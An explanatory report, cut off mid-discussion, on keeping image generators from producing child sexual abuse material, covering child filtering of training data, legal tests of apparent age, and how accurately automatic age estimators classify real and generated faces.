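# Age estimation of generated people and image generators trained without minors

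## What is the age of a person who does not exist?

Image generators are computer models that produce pictures from a written description, or prompt. These can include lifelike photographs of people who have never lived. Some people use the models to make sexual images of children. Such images are a form of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that in many countries' laws now includes AI-generated pictures. Developers have tried to prevent this misuse in two main ways. Some remove images of minors (people under 18) from a generator's training data, which is called child filtering. Some use software that estimates age from a face to check the apparent age of people in the finished pictures. Both methods require a person or a program to decide how old somebody in an image is.

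The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it taken down, publishes counts of the AI-generated material it finds. IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. These include only still images that analysts found and judged illegal, so the true volume is unknown and presumably larger. The IWF's annual page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives a slightly higher total for 2025 of 4,586, about 1% of all the abuse images its analysts recorded that year.

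### How a generator combines things it has seen separately

A developer trains an image generator on a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web. In the most common design, a diffusion model, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After each wrong prediction, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Over many millions of pictures, the model learns to link words with visual features, such as "glasses" with frames and lenses, or "beach" with sand and a flat horizon.

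To make a picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt to guide each one. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, write this as x = M(p, z), where the model M turns a prompt p and random noise z into an image x. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, so whether a generator "can" depict something is a matter of how often it does so over many attempts.

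An image generator can combine things that appeared only separately in its training pictures. After training on giraffes and on spacesuits, it can draw a giraffe in a spacesuit. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. In 2023, Okawa and colleagues studied it with simple coloured shapes, leaving certain combinations of shape, colour and size out of the training pictures and then asking the model for them. The model's success on a new combination behaved roughly like the product of its success on each part. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a model gets the colour right 90% of the time and the shape right 90% of the time, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. It then gets both right 81% of the time. If its success on the shape drops to 20%, its success on the combination drops to 18%. The hope behind child filtering is that a model that is worse at drawing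 children will also be worse at drawing any scene that includes one.

Real photographs are much more complex than coloured shapes, and nobody can yet predict which combinations a given generator can produce. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of guidelines by the American child-safety charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human, describes when and how models combine concepts as an open area of research.

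A generator may be able to produce CSAM even if its developer has deleted every illegal image from the training set. The set may still contain ordinary family photographs and lawful adult pornography, and a generator that learns from both may be able to combine them. Deleting CSAM is still essential, since a model can reproduce what it trained on, including images of real victims. But Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year under the guidelines, also concluded that removing CSAM from training datasets "isn't enough".

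### Which ingredient to remove

Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a yes-or-no property together with a function that determines whether an image depicts something with that property. CSAM as US law describes it combines two concepts, "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct". A developer who wants to prevent the combination has to remove at least one of them. Removing every image that depicts one of them also removes CSAM, which depicts both.

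A more drastic option is to remove all people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model that Nichol and colleagues trained this way, which could not generate people at all, even in harmless images. For most users, a generator with that limitation is a poor product.

An alternative is to remove sexual content from the training data and leave ordinary pictures of children in place, but this approach has a mixed record. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used open model, trained it without images that had scored high on an automatic test for sexual content, and other researchers later showed that it could still generate sexually explicit pictures. A good filter is hard to build partly because people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit. Creţu and colleagues chose to study the removal of children for this reason, calling "child" the narrower and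 less ambiguous concept.

That comparison is fair, but the line at 18 is only unambiguous when a person's date of birth is known. In a picture, no visible boundary separates a girl of 17 from a woman of 19, and any filter's errors will cluster around that line. The definition also has to cover more than photographs. Creţu and colleagues count as a child any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of a body, because a generator could learn a child's proportions from a sculpture or a drawing and use them in a realistic image. A later section discusses how well developers can find all of these pictures in a scraped dataset.

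### What Thorn recommends and what companies promised

Thorn and All Tech Is Human apply the point about combination in their guidelines, which recommend that developers of image, video and audio generators separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in their training data. Developers of open-source models should make "best efforts" not to include both in one training set. Developers of de-aging models, which film studios use to make actors look younger, should leave out adult sexual content entirely. The guidelines don't specify which of the two a general-purpose developer should remove, so either filtering out children or thoroughly removing sexual content would follow them.

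Thorn directs this measure at open models only, probably because a developer can no longer screen prompts or check pictures after publishing a model's parameters (its weights). Anyone can then run the model privately or train it further, so what it learned in training matters more. The developer of a closed-weight model can still use those checks, because people reach the model only through the company's own service.

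According to Thorn (2024), ten companies endorsed the principles behind the guidelines in April 2024. They were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Mistral AI, and two more specialised firms, Metaphysic and Civitai. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Creţu and colleagues say that companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google pledged to follow the recommendations. That is a generous reading, because the principle they signed commits them to "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in training data, but not to removing children or using any particular method. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

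Most of what is known about what the companies did next comes from their own accounts. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected these for Thorn's first annual progress report and state that Thorn did not audit them. Several signatories had little to filter. Civitai and Invoke train no models of their own, Anthropic had released no model with image output by March 2025, and Mistral AI relied on another firm, Black Forest Labs, for image generation. Google, Meta and OpenAI described removing CSAM from their training data. The argument about combination shows that this step is insufficient, and in their survey answers the three companies did not mention keeping children apart from lawful sexual content. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred to reports they had already published.

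Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic video for film studios, is the only company in the survey that described sorting its data by both sexual content and the presence of children. It uses its own software to detect each, so that no model trains on the two together. It said its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools generally performed worse. This is one company's experience with studio footage, where contracts require the consent of everybody on screen, but it suggests that age is harder to detect than sexual content, even under good conditions. In its October 2025 review, Thorn wrote that more companies needed measures against the combination of these concepts.

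### Chronological age and apparent age

A real person has a chronological age, the time since their birth, which a document can usually establish. They also have an apparent age, the age that viewers or software would attribute to them from an image. The two often differ, because lighting, make-up, clothing, illness and camera angle all change how old someone looks. Viewers also disagree with each other, so apparent age is better thought of as a spread of judgments than as one number. If five viewers put a woman at 17, 19, 20, 22 and 24, her apparent age might be reported as the average, 20.4, even though one of them took her for a minor.

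Researchers can compare a real person's estimated age with their actual age when the photograph was taken. If a woman was 23, an estimate of 20.4 is 2.6 years too low. Repeating this comparison for thousands of photographs measures how wrong the viewers or the software tend to be.

A generated person has no date of birth from which to calculate an age, only an apparent age. Researchers can test whether viewers agree with one another and whether software estimates match those of viewers, but not whether either is correct. Creţu and colleagues therefore asked human raters to estimate the age of each child in the pictures their generators produced. IWF analysts similarly judge by appearance when they sort AI-generated images by age. In 2025 they placed 44% of these images in the band from 7 to 10 years.

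The prompt doesn't settle how old a generated person is, because the generator may follow it badly. A user can ask for "a 30-year-old teacher" and get a picture of someone who most viewers would think is 16.

Some generated pictures show the likeness of a particular real child, sometimes a known victim of abuse. That child has a birth date, though the figure in the picture may look older or younger than the child. A wholly generated person has no birth date. The same was true of drawings and cartoon characters long before generators existed, and an author can declare a character to be any age.

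### Legal tests of age

Laws on CSAM developed around photographs of real children, where chronological age was the obvious thing to prove. Each legal system has since had to decide how to treat images of people who only look like children.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the United States Supreme Court held that states could ban sexual images of minors even when the images were not legally obscene, largely because making them harms the children shown. In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. This covered pictures made entirely by computer and films in which a young-looking adult plays a teenager. The Court struck that wording down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that such images record no crime and that making them harms no child, so the argument from *Ferber* did not apply. The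 government had argued that abusers might use the images to groom children, and that realistic fakes would make it hard to prove that any picture showed a real child. The majority thought these harms too indirect to justify banning otherwise lawful speech. Justice O'Connor, who agreed only in part, would have upheld the ban on computer-made images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

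Congress adopted something close to O'Connor's reading in the PROTECT Act of 2003. The federal definition now covers images made using a real minor and images altered to show an identifiable minor. In both cases, the relevant age is the real person's chronological age. The definition also covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from images of a minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor engaged in the conduct. This test depends on both apparent age and realism. In many cases a defendant can still raise the defence that no actual minor was used, unless the image shows an identifiable one.

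The "indistinguishable" test does not cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. A separate federal obscenity statute from 2003 covers them even if the minor does not exist, but prosecutors generally have to show that the image is obscene, which is a harder standard to meet. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count by the organisation Enough Abuse, which found that 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. States passed more than half of these laws in 2024 and 2025.

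In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 uses both ideas of age. For an ordinary photograph, the court considers from the evidence as a whole whether the person was under 18 at the time. Since 1994 the Act has also covered pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer graphics or in any other way. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it conveys, even if some of the physical characteristics are those of an adult. Under the Act's wording, this test does not depend on the age the maker claims for the figure.

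Cartoons and other non-photographic images come under a different British law, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which made it an offence to possess a prohibited image of a child. The Act uses the same test of impression and states that the child may be imaginary, but it also requires that the image be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. IWF analysts follow this division, treating realistic AI-generated images as photographs and listing cartoon-like ones separately. In 2025 they classed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic and 81 as cartoon-like.

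The European Union's 2011 directive defines a child as anyone under 18, but its definition of illegal material also covers "any person appearing to be a child" and "realistic images" of a child. Member states may choose not to punish cases in which the person who looked like a child was in fact 18 or over, so a real person's actual age can override their apparent age. They also have some discretion over realistic images that a person makes and keeps only for private use. National laws differ as a result, and IWF notes that AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state. According to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), EU legislators were still negotiating a replacement for the directive in March 2026. Creţu and colleagues observe that the treatment of purely fictional drawings varies even more between countries.

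For a realistic picture of a generated person, the American, English and European definitions all depend on the impression the picture gives a viewer. None of them specifies a number of viewers, a margin of error or a role for software. A developer building a filter has to decide all three, and a program's estimate of 17.6 years has no special standing under any of the definitions.

### Measuring mistakes

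Any method for finding minors in images can miss a minor or wrongly flag an image that has none. The table gives invented counts for a program that examines 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show a minor.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a minor | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Shows no minor | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of images with a minor that the program flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate is the share of images without a minor that the program flags, here 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that show a minor, here 900 out of 1,350, or about 67%.

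When child filtering is applied to training data, the detection rate shows what share of the images of minors is removed. At a rate of 90%, a dataset with ten million such images would still contain a million after filtering. False alarms remove pictures of adults, most likely those who look young. If the filter checks finished pictures instead, a false alarm keeps a user from getting a lawful image of an adult.

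Precision depends heavily on how common minors are in the collection. If the same program, with the same detection and false alarm rates, is given 10,000 photographs of which only 100 show a minor, it flags 90 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, so its precision falls to about 15%. A precision figure from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different proportion of minors.

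Plain accuracy, the share of all images that a program classifies correctly, can mislead even more. In the table it is 94.5%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 90% while missing every child. Metaphysic's figure of around 95% for its sexual-content detector is this kind of accuracy, and we can't tell how much sexual content the detector missed without knowing how much was in the test.

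All of these calculations require knowing which row of the table an image belongs in. Recorded birth dates settle this for photographs of real people, but for generated people human raters have to judge the age, so the rates measure how closely the program agrees with those raters. If the raters judge a figure to be 19 and the program estimates 16, the result is a false alarm, but it would be a correct detection if a different group of raters had judged the figure to be a minor, as they might have. A detection rate for generated images therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many people judged each image and how they settled disagreements.

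## How do automatic age estimators work, and how accurate are they on photographs?

Automatic age estimators are easiest to test on photographs of real people, whose birth dates are known. Demand for them comes mainly from shops, social networks and adult websites that must check whether customers are old enough, so test results from the age-check industry are the obvious place to start.

### From pixels to an age

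An estimator first finds the face. A detector, usually a small neural network, returns a box around each face in the picture, often with the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The program then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are level and a standard distance apart, and crops the result to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. The later steps then don't have to handle every possible tilt and distance.

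A larger network converts the crop into hundreds or thousands of numbers called features, and a final step turns these into an age. Training adjusts the network on photographs of people of known age until the features capture whatever helps predict those ages. Nobody specifies what each feature should measure. The features may reflect wrinkles, skin texture and the proportions of the face, but also hairstyles, glasses or the colours produced by an old camera.

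The ages attached to training photographs can be wrong. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) points out that a model trained on declared birth dates learns to predict the declared ages, whether or not they are true. In one of its examples, a photograph from a public celebrity dataset has a recorded age of 16 and an estimated age of 75.5. The gap is so large that the recorded age is probably wrong.

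*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes two more parts of commercial age checks. One tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, which is irrelevant for pictures from a dataset or a generator. The other, which any filter also needs, is a rule that turns the estimate into a decision, such as "pass anyone with an estimated age of 18 or more".

### Three ways to predict the age

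Regression, the most direct design, outputs a single number and is trained to reduce the gap between that number and the true age. *MobileAgeNet* (2026) describes a regression estimator light enough for mobile phones. The other two types of method, classification by age and ordinal ranking, output more than a single number, which can help with faces near the age cutoff.

Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) treated each year of age as a separate category in a system called DEX, short for Deep EXpectation. Their network has 101 outputs, one for each age from 0 to 100, and assigns a probability p(k) to each age k. The estimate is the average of all these ages, weighted by probability:

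estimated age = Σ k × p(k), for k from 0 to 100

Suppose the network assigns 20% to age 16, 30% to 17, 30% to 18, 10% to 19 and 10% to 24. The estimate is the weighted average, 3.2 + 5.1 + 5.4 + 1.9 + 2.4 = 18.0. This passes a threshold of 18, even though half the probability is on ages below 18. A more cautious filter could add up the probabilities below 18 instead of using the average. Plain classification also has a weakness in training, because it treats a guess of 19 for an 18-year-old as no better than a guess of 60.

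Geng, Yin and Zhou (2013) had already proposed a remedy for that weakness by replacing the single correct age with a spread over neighbouring ages. The target for each age k is proportional to exp(−(k − a)² / 2s²), a bell curve centred on the true age a, with a width s that the developer chooses. With a width of one year, the label for a photograph of a 17-year-old puts about 40% on 17, 24% each on 16 and 18, and 5% each on 15 and 19. Training pulls the network's probabilities towards that curve. Each photograph thus provides some information about adjacent ages, which helps when photographs of a particular age are scarce. The drawback is that about 30% of this 17-year-old's label lies on ages of 18 and over. The label's average is still 17, but a filter that adds up the probabilities below 18 has to allow for this spread.

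Ordinal ranking makes use of the fact that ages come in order. Niu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the person is older than 0, older than 1, and so on. The estimate is a count of the questions for which "yes" is the likelier answer:

estimated age = number of ages k for which P(older than k) > 0.5

If the probability is 0.9 for "older than 16", 0.6 for "older than 17" and 0.4 for "older than 18", the answer is yes for every age from 0 to 17. That makes 18 yeses, so the estimated age is 18. A filter for minors can use the "older than 17" output directly, because in completed years it means 18 or over, and a value of 0.6 means the case is close. The answers can be inconsistent, such as a yes for "older than 20" and a no for "older than 18". Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2020) prevented this with a design in which all the questions share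 the same weights and differ only in their cut-off.

The choice among these methods seems to matter relatively little. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2024) compared them under equal conditions and found the differences negligible compared with the effects of alignment, image resolution, how much of the head the crop includes, and the amount of pretraining data.

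### Using the body and the rest of the scene

All of these methods fail if the program can't find a face, which is a serious gap for child filtering because a picture may show a child from behind or only part of a child's body. MiVOLO, which Kuprashevich and Tolstykh introduced in 2023, takes separate crops of each person's face and body and combines their features in a single network. It can still estimate age from the body alone when the face is hidden. Estimates from the body are uncertain, though, because a picture often gives no scale for judging height, and body proportions change little in the last years before 18.

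Instead of a specialised estimator, a developer can use a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures in text. Such a model can use the whole scene, including clothes, furniture and other people. This helps when the face is small, but the setting can also skew the estimate. The answer may change with the wording of the question, so a developer has to measure the error for each combination of model and question before relying on it.

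### Mean absolute error and the NIST tests

The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE). For n photographs with true ages a and estimated ages â, it is

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |â − a|

If people aged 17, 20 and 30 get estimates of 19, 19 and 36, the errors are 2, 1 and 6 years, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 3 years. The MAE doesn't distinguish estimates that are too high from those that are too low. An estimator that is always three years too high has the same MAE as one that is always three years too low, but the first would classify every 15-year-old as an adult, while the second would classify no minors as adults.

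The largest public tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers from any country can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months, and NIST runs it on photographs kept on its own servers. In the first round, which used a database of six million images, *Performance of Automated Age Estimation Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2014) reported a best MAE of 4.3 years. That algorithm came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. Ten years later, NIST tested six new algorithms on visa photographs from the 2014 study, and the best MAE was 3.1 years.

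*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports on the current series, which uses about eleven million photographs from four government collections. By the August 2025 update, the series covered 33 algorithms. The table gives their MAE in years for people aged 18 to 24, with medians calculated from the 33 results. The details of the photographs come from NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on a single algorithm.

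| Photographs | Typical picture | Lowest MAE | Median MAE | Highest MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest mugshots | Frontal, most often 480×640 pixels | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Immigration applications | Plain background, no glasses, 300×300 pixels | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Border crossings | Webcam, often off-angle or poorly lit, 240×300 pixels | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Mexican visa applications | Some are photographs of prints, 252×300 pixels | 2.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

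Accuracy varies much more between good and bad algorithms than between photo sets. But an algorithm that does well on one kind of picture may not do well on another. One had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs.

NIST has continued to update its figures in 2026, most recently on 29 July according to Rijo. In January, the trade news site Biometric Update quoted the chief executive of Yoti, a British age-check company, on an MAE of 1.71 years for the company's newest algorithm (*Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*). That figure covers white men aged 18 to 30 in fairly high-resolution mugshots, which is about as favourable a case as NIST tests. In February, Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest errors so far for people born in West Africa, at 2.5 years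 for men and 2.9 for women (*ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*).

The best estimators get similar results for teenagers. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* put the lowest MAE for ages 13 to 16 at about two years in August 2025. But two years is a large error in that range, and Rijo cites a finding by the British regulator Ofcom that few products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

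### How often a 17-year-old passes

To estimate the share of minors who pass as adults from an MAE, we need to know how the errors are distributed. The simplest assumption is that they follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The MAE is then about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so an MAE of 2.5 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 years.

A person who has just turned 17 passes a threshold of 18 if the estimate is at least one year, or 0.32 standard deviations, too high, which happens about 37% of the time. To pass a threshold of 25, the estimate has to be at least eight years, or 2.55 standard deviations, too high, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and for adults whom the filter wrongly rejects.

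| Threshold | 17-year-olds who pass | 21-year-olds turned away | 25-year-olds turned away | 30-year-olds turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 17% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 90% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 28 | 0.02% | 99% | 83% | 26% |

A threshold of 18 lets many 17-year-olds through, even with an accurate estimator. Under these assumptions, someone about to turn 18 passes half the time. A threshold of 25 is much safer under the same assumptions, but in NIST's data real estimators do worse than the bell curve predicts.

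Hanaoka and colleagues report, for each age, the share of people whom an algorithm estimates to be 25 or older. When a minor passes, they call it a false positive, because the algorithm has wrongly confirmed that the person is old enough. For a filter that searches for minors, the same mistake is a missed detection, so a 2% pass rate means a 98% detection rate. Three of the 33 algorithms had an MAE of 2.5 years on the immigration application photographs, the same as in the worked example. The table compares their pass rates with the calculated ones.

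| | Age 14, threshold 25 | Age 17, threshold 25 | Age 20, threshold 25 | Age 17, threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.02% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.02% |
| Cognitec (first entry) | 0.3% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics (first entry) | 0.8% | 5.5% | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Czech Technical University (second entry) | 1.3% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 1.1% |

At a threshold of 25, these algorithms pass 17-year-olds five to twelve times as often as the calculation predicts, and the gap is larger at 28. Some of the difference comes from how NIST counts. A group of 17-year-olds includes people who are nearly 18. The pass rates also give equal weight to both sexes and six regions of birth, while the MAE reflects the mix of people in the photographs. Even so, if everyone in the group were 17 and a half, the bell curve would predict a pass rate of only 0.8%.

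Very large errors are also more common in practice than they would be if errors were normally distributed. With an MAE of 2.5 years, the sizes of normally distributed errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, but for these three algorithms it was 2.2 to 2.4 years. Large errors are rare enough to have little effect on the MAE, but a minor passes a threshold of 25 only when the estimator makes a large error. An estimator can also be biased at particular ages. For example, if most of its training photographs show people in their thirties, it may overestimate the ages of teenagers.

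For these reasons, the MAE is a poor guide to which estimator protects best. Incode's first algorithm had a higher MAE than the Czech one on the same photographs (3.0 years against 2.5), yet it passed a smaller share of 17-year-olds (4.7% against 6.4%). *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* found the same problem among older people. Its estimator had an MAE of 2.94 years but wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people at a threshold of 60, and 11.0% even with a tolerance band.

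The best algorithm in the August 2025 tables, from the French company Idemia, passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. The median algorithm passed 7.8%, and the worst passed more than half. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest false positive rate at that threshold was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for an algorithm from Dermalog. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 1.9%, because the article doesn't state which ages it covers.

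Younger children pass far less often. The Idemia algorithm that passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds passed only 0.1% of 14-year-olds. If estimators work as well on generated faces, they should catch pictures of apparent 10-year-olds much more reliably than those of apparent 17-year-olds.

Developers can also train a program only to decide whether a person is over an age threshold. NIST's test allows them to submit such a classifier alongside an age estimate, but Hanaoka and colleagues found no algorithm for which it did better than comparing the estimated age with the threshold.

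### Sex, region and picture quality

Estimators make more mistakes about some groups than others. Of the 33 algorithms, 30 passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys at a threshold of 25. Yoti's third entry passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. An estimator tested mainly on boys could therefore seem several times safer than it is for girls.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and does not try to measure skin tone from the photographs. Among 17-year-old men, the algorithm with the widest gap passed 6% of those born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. That algorithm was weak overall, but better ones had gaps too. Innovatrics's first entry passed 20% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa and about 1% of those born in Eastern Europe. Two algorithms from Dermalog had the opposite gap, passing 31% of 17-year-old women born in Eastern Europe,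 more than double their rates for women from East Africa. Raising the threshold by the same number of years for everybody does not remove differences like these, and a threshold chosen for the average person protects some groups of children much less than others.

Newer algorithms seem to be narrowing the gaps between groups. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that these gaps were shrinking among the latest entries, and that Innovatrics had brought its MAE for men and women from East Africa below 3.5 years.

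Picture quality also affects the results. Most algorithms did worse on border photographs than on application photographs, and Hanaoka and colleagues note that this holds when the two sets show the same people. The centres of the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart in border photographs and 69 in visa photographs. Jumio's algorithm had an MAE of 3.4 years for young adults in application photographs and 5.6 years in border photographs, and it produced no estimate for 4.3% of the young adults at the border. A developer has to decide in advance how a filter handles such failures, because a picture with no estimate may still show a minor. Glasses increased the errors of four of the six algorithms in the 2024 tests.

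NIST also ran the algorithms on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina has taken of himself nearly every day since 2000, always with the same technique. Rijo reports that the day-to-day estimates varied with a standard deviation of more than two years even for the steadiest of the six algorithms in the first round. All six overestimated Kalina's age by around five years. Averaging the estimates from many pictures of one person would reduce the daily variation but not the five-year overestimate. A person who looks old for their age will tend to pass repeatedly, whereas the worked example treats each error as an independent draw.

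The four main photo collections are also fairly easy cases. They mostly show one person facing a camera in an official setting, and NIST did not measure the effects of cosmetics or disguises. Web photographs include crowds, profiles, heavily edited images and faces only a few pixels wide. NIST's figures are therefore probably close to the best the same algorithms could do on a scraped dataset.

### The cost of a safety margin

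A safety margin is the gap between the legal age and the estimated age that a system requires. Rijo describes a threshold of 25 as standard in age checks where the legal limit is 18. Someone estimated to be under 25 has to prove their age another way, for example with an identity document or a credit card.

A wider margin lets fewer minors through and stops more adults. For one company's algorithm, raising the threshold from 25 to 31 cut the share of underage people who passed from 2.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults stopped from 8.2% to 19.9%. The adult percentages are averages that include many people in their forties and older, whom the system almost never stops.

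Nearly all the adults stopped by a high threshold are young. The Idemia algorithm with the lowest pass rate for 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25 also passed only 3.0% of 18-year-olds, 5.7% of 19-year-olds and 10.2% of 20-year-olds. Even a perfect algorithm would stop every 20-year-old at that threshold, but a more accurate estimator would allow a lower threshold with the same protection.

The right threshold depends on which mistakes matter most. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the ranking of algorithms changes with the threshold, the mix of ages and groups, and the image resolution. The identity study recommends reporting errors at the threshold in use and choosing the margin on different photographs from those in the final test. A margin chosen to suit the test photographs will perform better on them than in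 practice.

The trade-off is worse for the developer of an image generator than for a website. A 20-year-old customer who fails an age check can show a passport, but a generated woman who looks 20 has no proof of age. If the estimator performed the same on generated faces as on photographs, a filter with a threshold of 25 would block about nine in ten pictures of generated women who look 20. The developer can block fewer of them by applying the high threshold only to pictures that a separate detector marks as sexual, since blocking an ordinary portrait of a young adult protects nobody. A training-data filter with the same margin would remove most photographs of people in their late teens and early twenties, along with those of children.

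## Do age estimators work on generated people?

A threshold of 25 was estimated to block nine in ten pictures of generated women who look 20, but that estimate assumed that age estimators perform as well on generated faces as on photographs. Generated people have no birth dates, so researchers testing this assumption have to replace the true age with the age requested in the prompt, the age viewers attribute to the person, or the output of another estimator.

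### What each comparison can show

Suppose a prompt requests a person of age r, viewers judge the person in the picture to be v on average, and an estimator returns e. The gap between the estimate and the request has two parts:

e − r = (e − v) + (v − r)

The first part, e − v, is the estimator's error, measured against the age viewers see. The second, v − r, is the generator's error, measured against the requested age. If the prompt specifies 17, viewers say 20 and the estimator gives 21, the gap is four years, and three of them come from the generator. A study that records only the requested and estimated ages can't separate the two errors. The errors can also cancel. If the estimator gives 17 for the same picture, the gap is zero, and the study counts the estimate as perfect even though it is three years below the age viewers see.

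The estimator's error matters most for an output filter, because the legal tests for realistic generated pictures depend on the impression a picture gives a viewer. A developer who relies on screening prompts is more affected by the generator's error.

The requested age is only a rough guide to how old a generated person looks, even when the generator roughly follows the prompt. Hareli and David (2026), in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, requested "young" adults of different body weights and showed each of 606 people one of 72 pictures. Thin figures looked 29 on average and the heaviest group 36. Smiling figures looked three to four years younger than sad or neutral ones, but this difference was not consistent in a second experiment that used the same characters for every expression.

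Viewers are a better reference, and their combined judgments can be very consistent. In *Testing for individual differences in the effects of men's physical attractiveness*, 20 women judged the ages of 200 generated male faces. Their ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, which measures the consistency of the panel's average on a scale with a maximum of 1. With 20 raters, this corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.7 between pairs of raters. The faces also covered a wide range of ages, so agreement was easier than it would be for faces that all look between 15 and 21.

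Comparing two estimators reveals the least, because errors they share cancel out. If both treat smooth skin as a sign of youth, they will agree on a smooth-skinned face and both be wrong. Shared errors are likely, since Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, found that AI estimators had the same biases as people when judging photographs, but stronger.

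### Estimators as judges of artificially aged faces

Researchers had the same difficulty with software that alters a photograph to show a person at another age. In *Synthetic Face Ageing*, Yao, Farooq and colleagues (2024) tested three such programs, SAM, CUSP and AgeTransGAN, on celebrity portraits, with target ages from 20 to over 70. They then estimated the ages of the altered faces with DEX, which averages over 101 age categories, and with a newer estimator by Hsu and colleagues.

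The estimates tended towards the middle of the range. They were slightly too high for SAM's 20-year-olds and slightly too low for its 60-year-olds. They were also too low for AgeTransGAN's faces from age 40 upwards. Yao and colleagues concluded that SAM was slightly more accurate than the others. But an estimator biased towards middle ages could make these errors even on perfectly aged faces.

The test was also partly circular. SAM's developers used an age-estimating network to train it, AgeTransGAN contains an age classifier, and Hsu and colleagues created both AgeTransGAN and one of the two estimators. A program trained with one estimator may produce faces that a similar estimator places at the target age, even if they don't look that age to people. And since no target age was below 20, the results can't show how either estimator performs on minors.

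Generators make some age errors that are visible without an estimator. *AgeBooth* (2025) compared generators that make new pictures of a particular person from a reference photograph. The generators often copied too much from the reference, so old people lacked white hair and young people looked too mature. These observations come from researchers proposing a competing method.

### Three generators and two estimators

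The most direct test of whether generators depict the requested age is *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (Novikov, Vranka and colleagues, February 2025). The researchers gave 12,960 prompts to each of three generators: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Epic Realism, a version of the older Stable Diffusion XL. Each prompt requested a realistic selfie of one person of a specified age, nationality and gender. The prompts covered 30 ages from 10 to 78 and 212 nationalities, with equal numbers of men and women.

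The researchers then ran every picture through MiVOLO-D1, a public version of the face-and-body estimator described earlier, and JAM, a proprietary system that their company uses in its products. The study treats the estimates as the truth in its abstract and the requested age as the truth in its methods section. The MAE is the same either way because it measures the gap e − r, which combines both errors.

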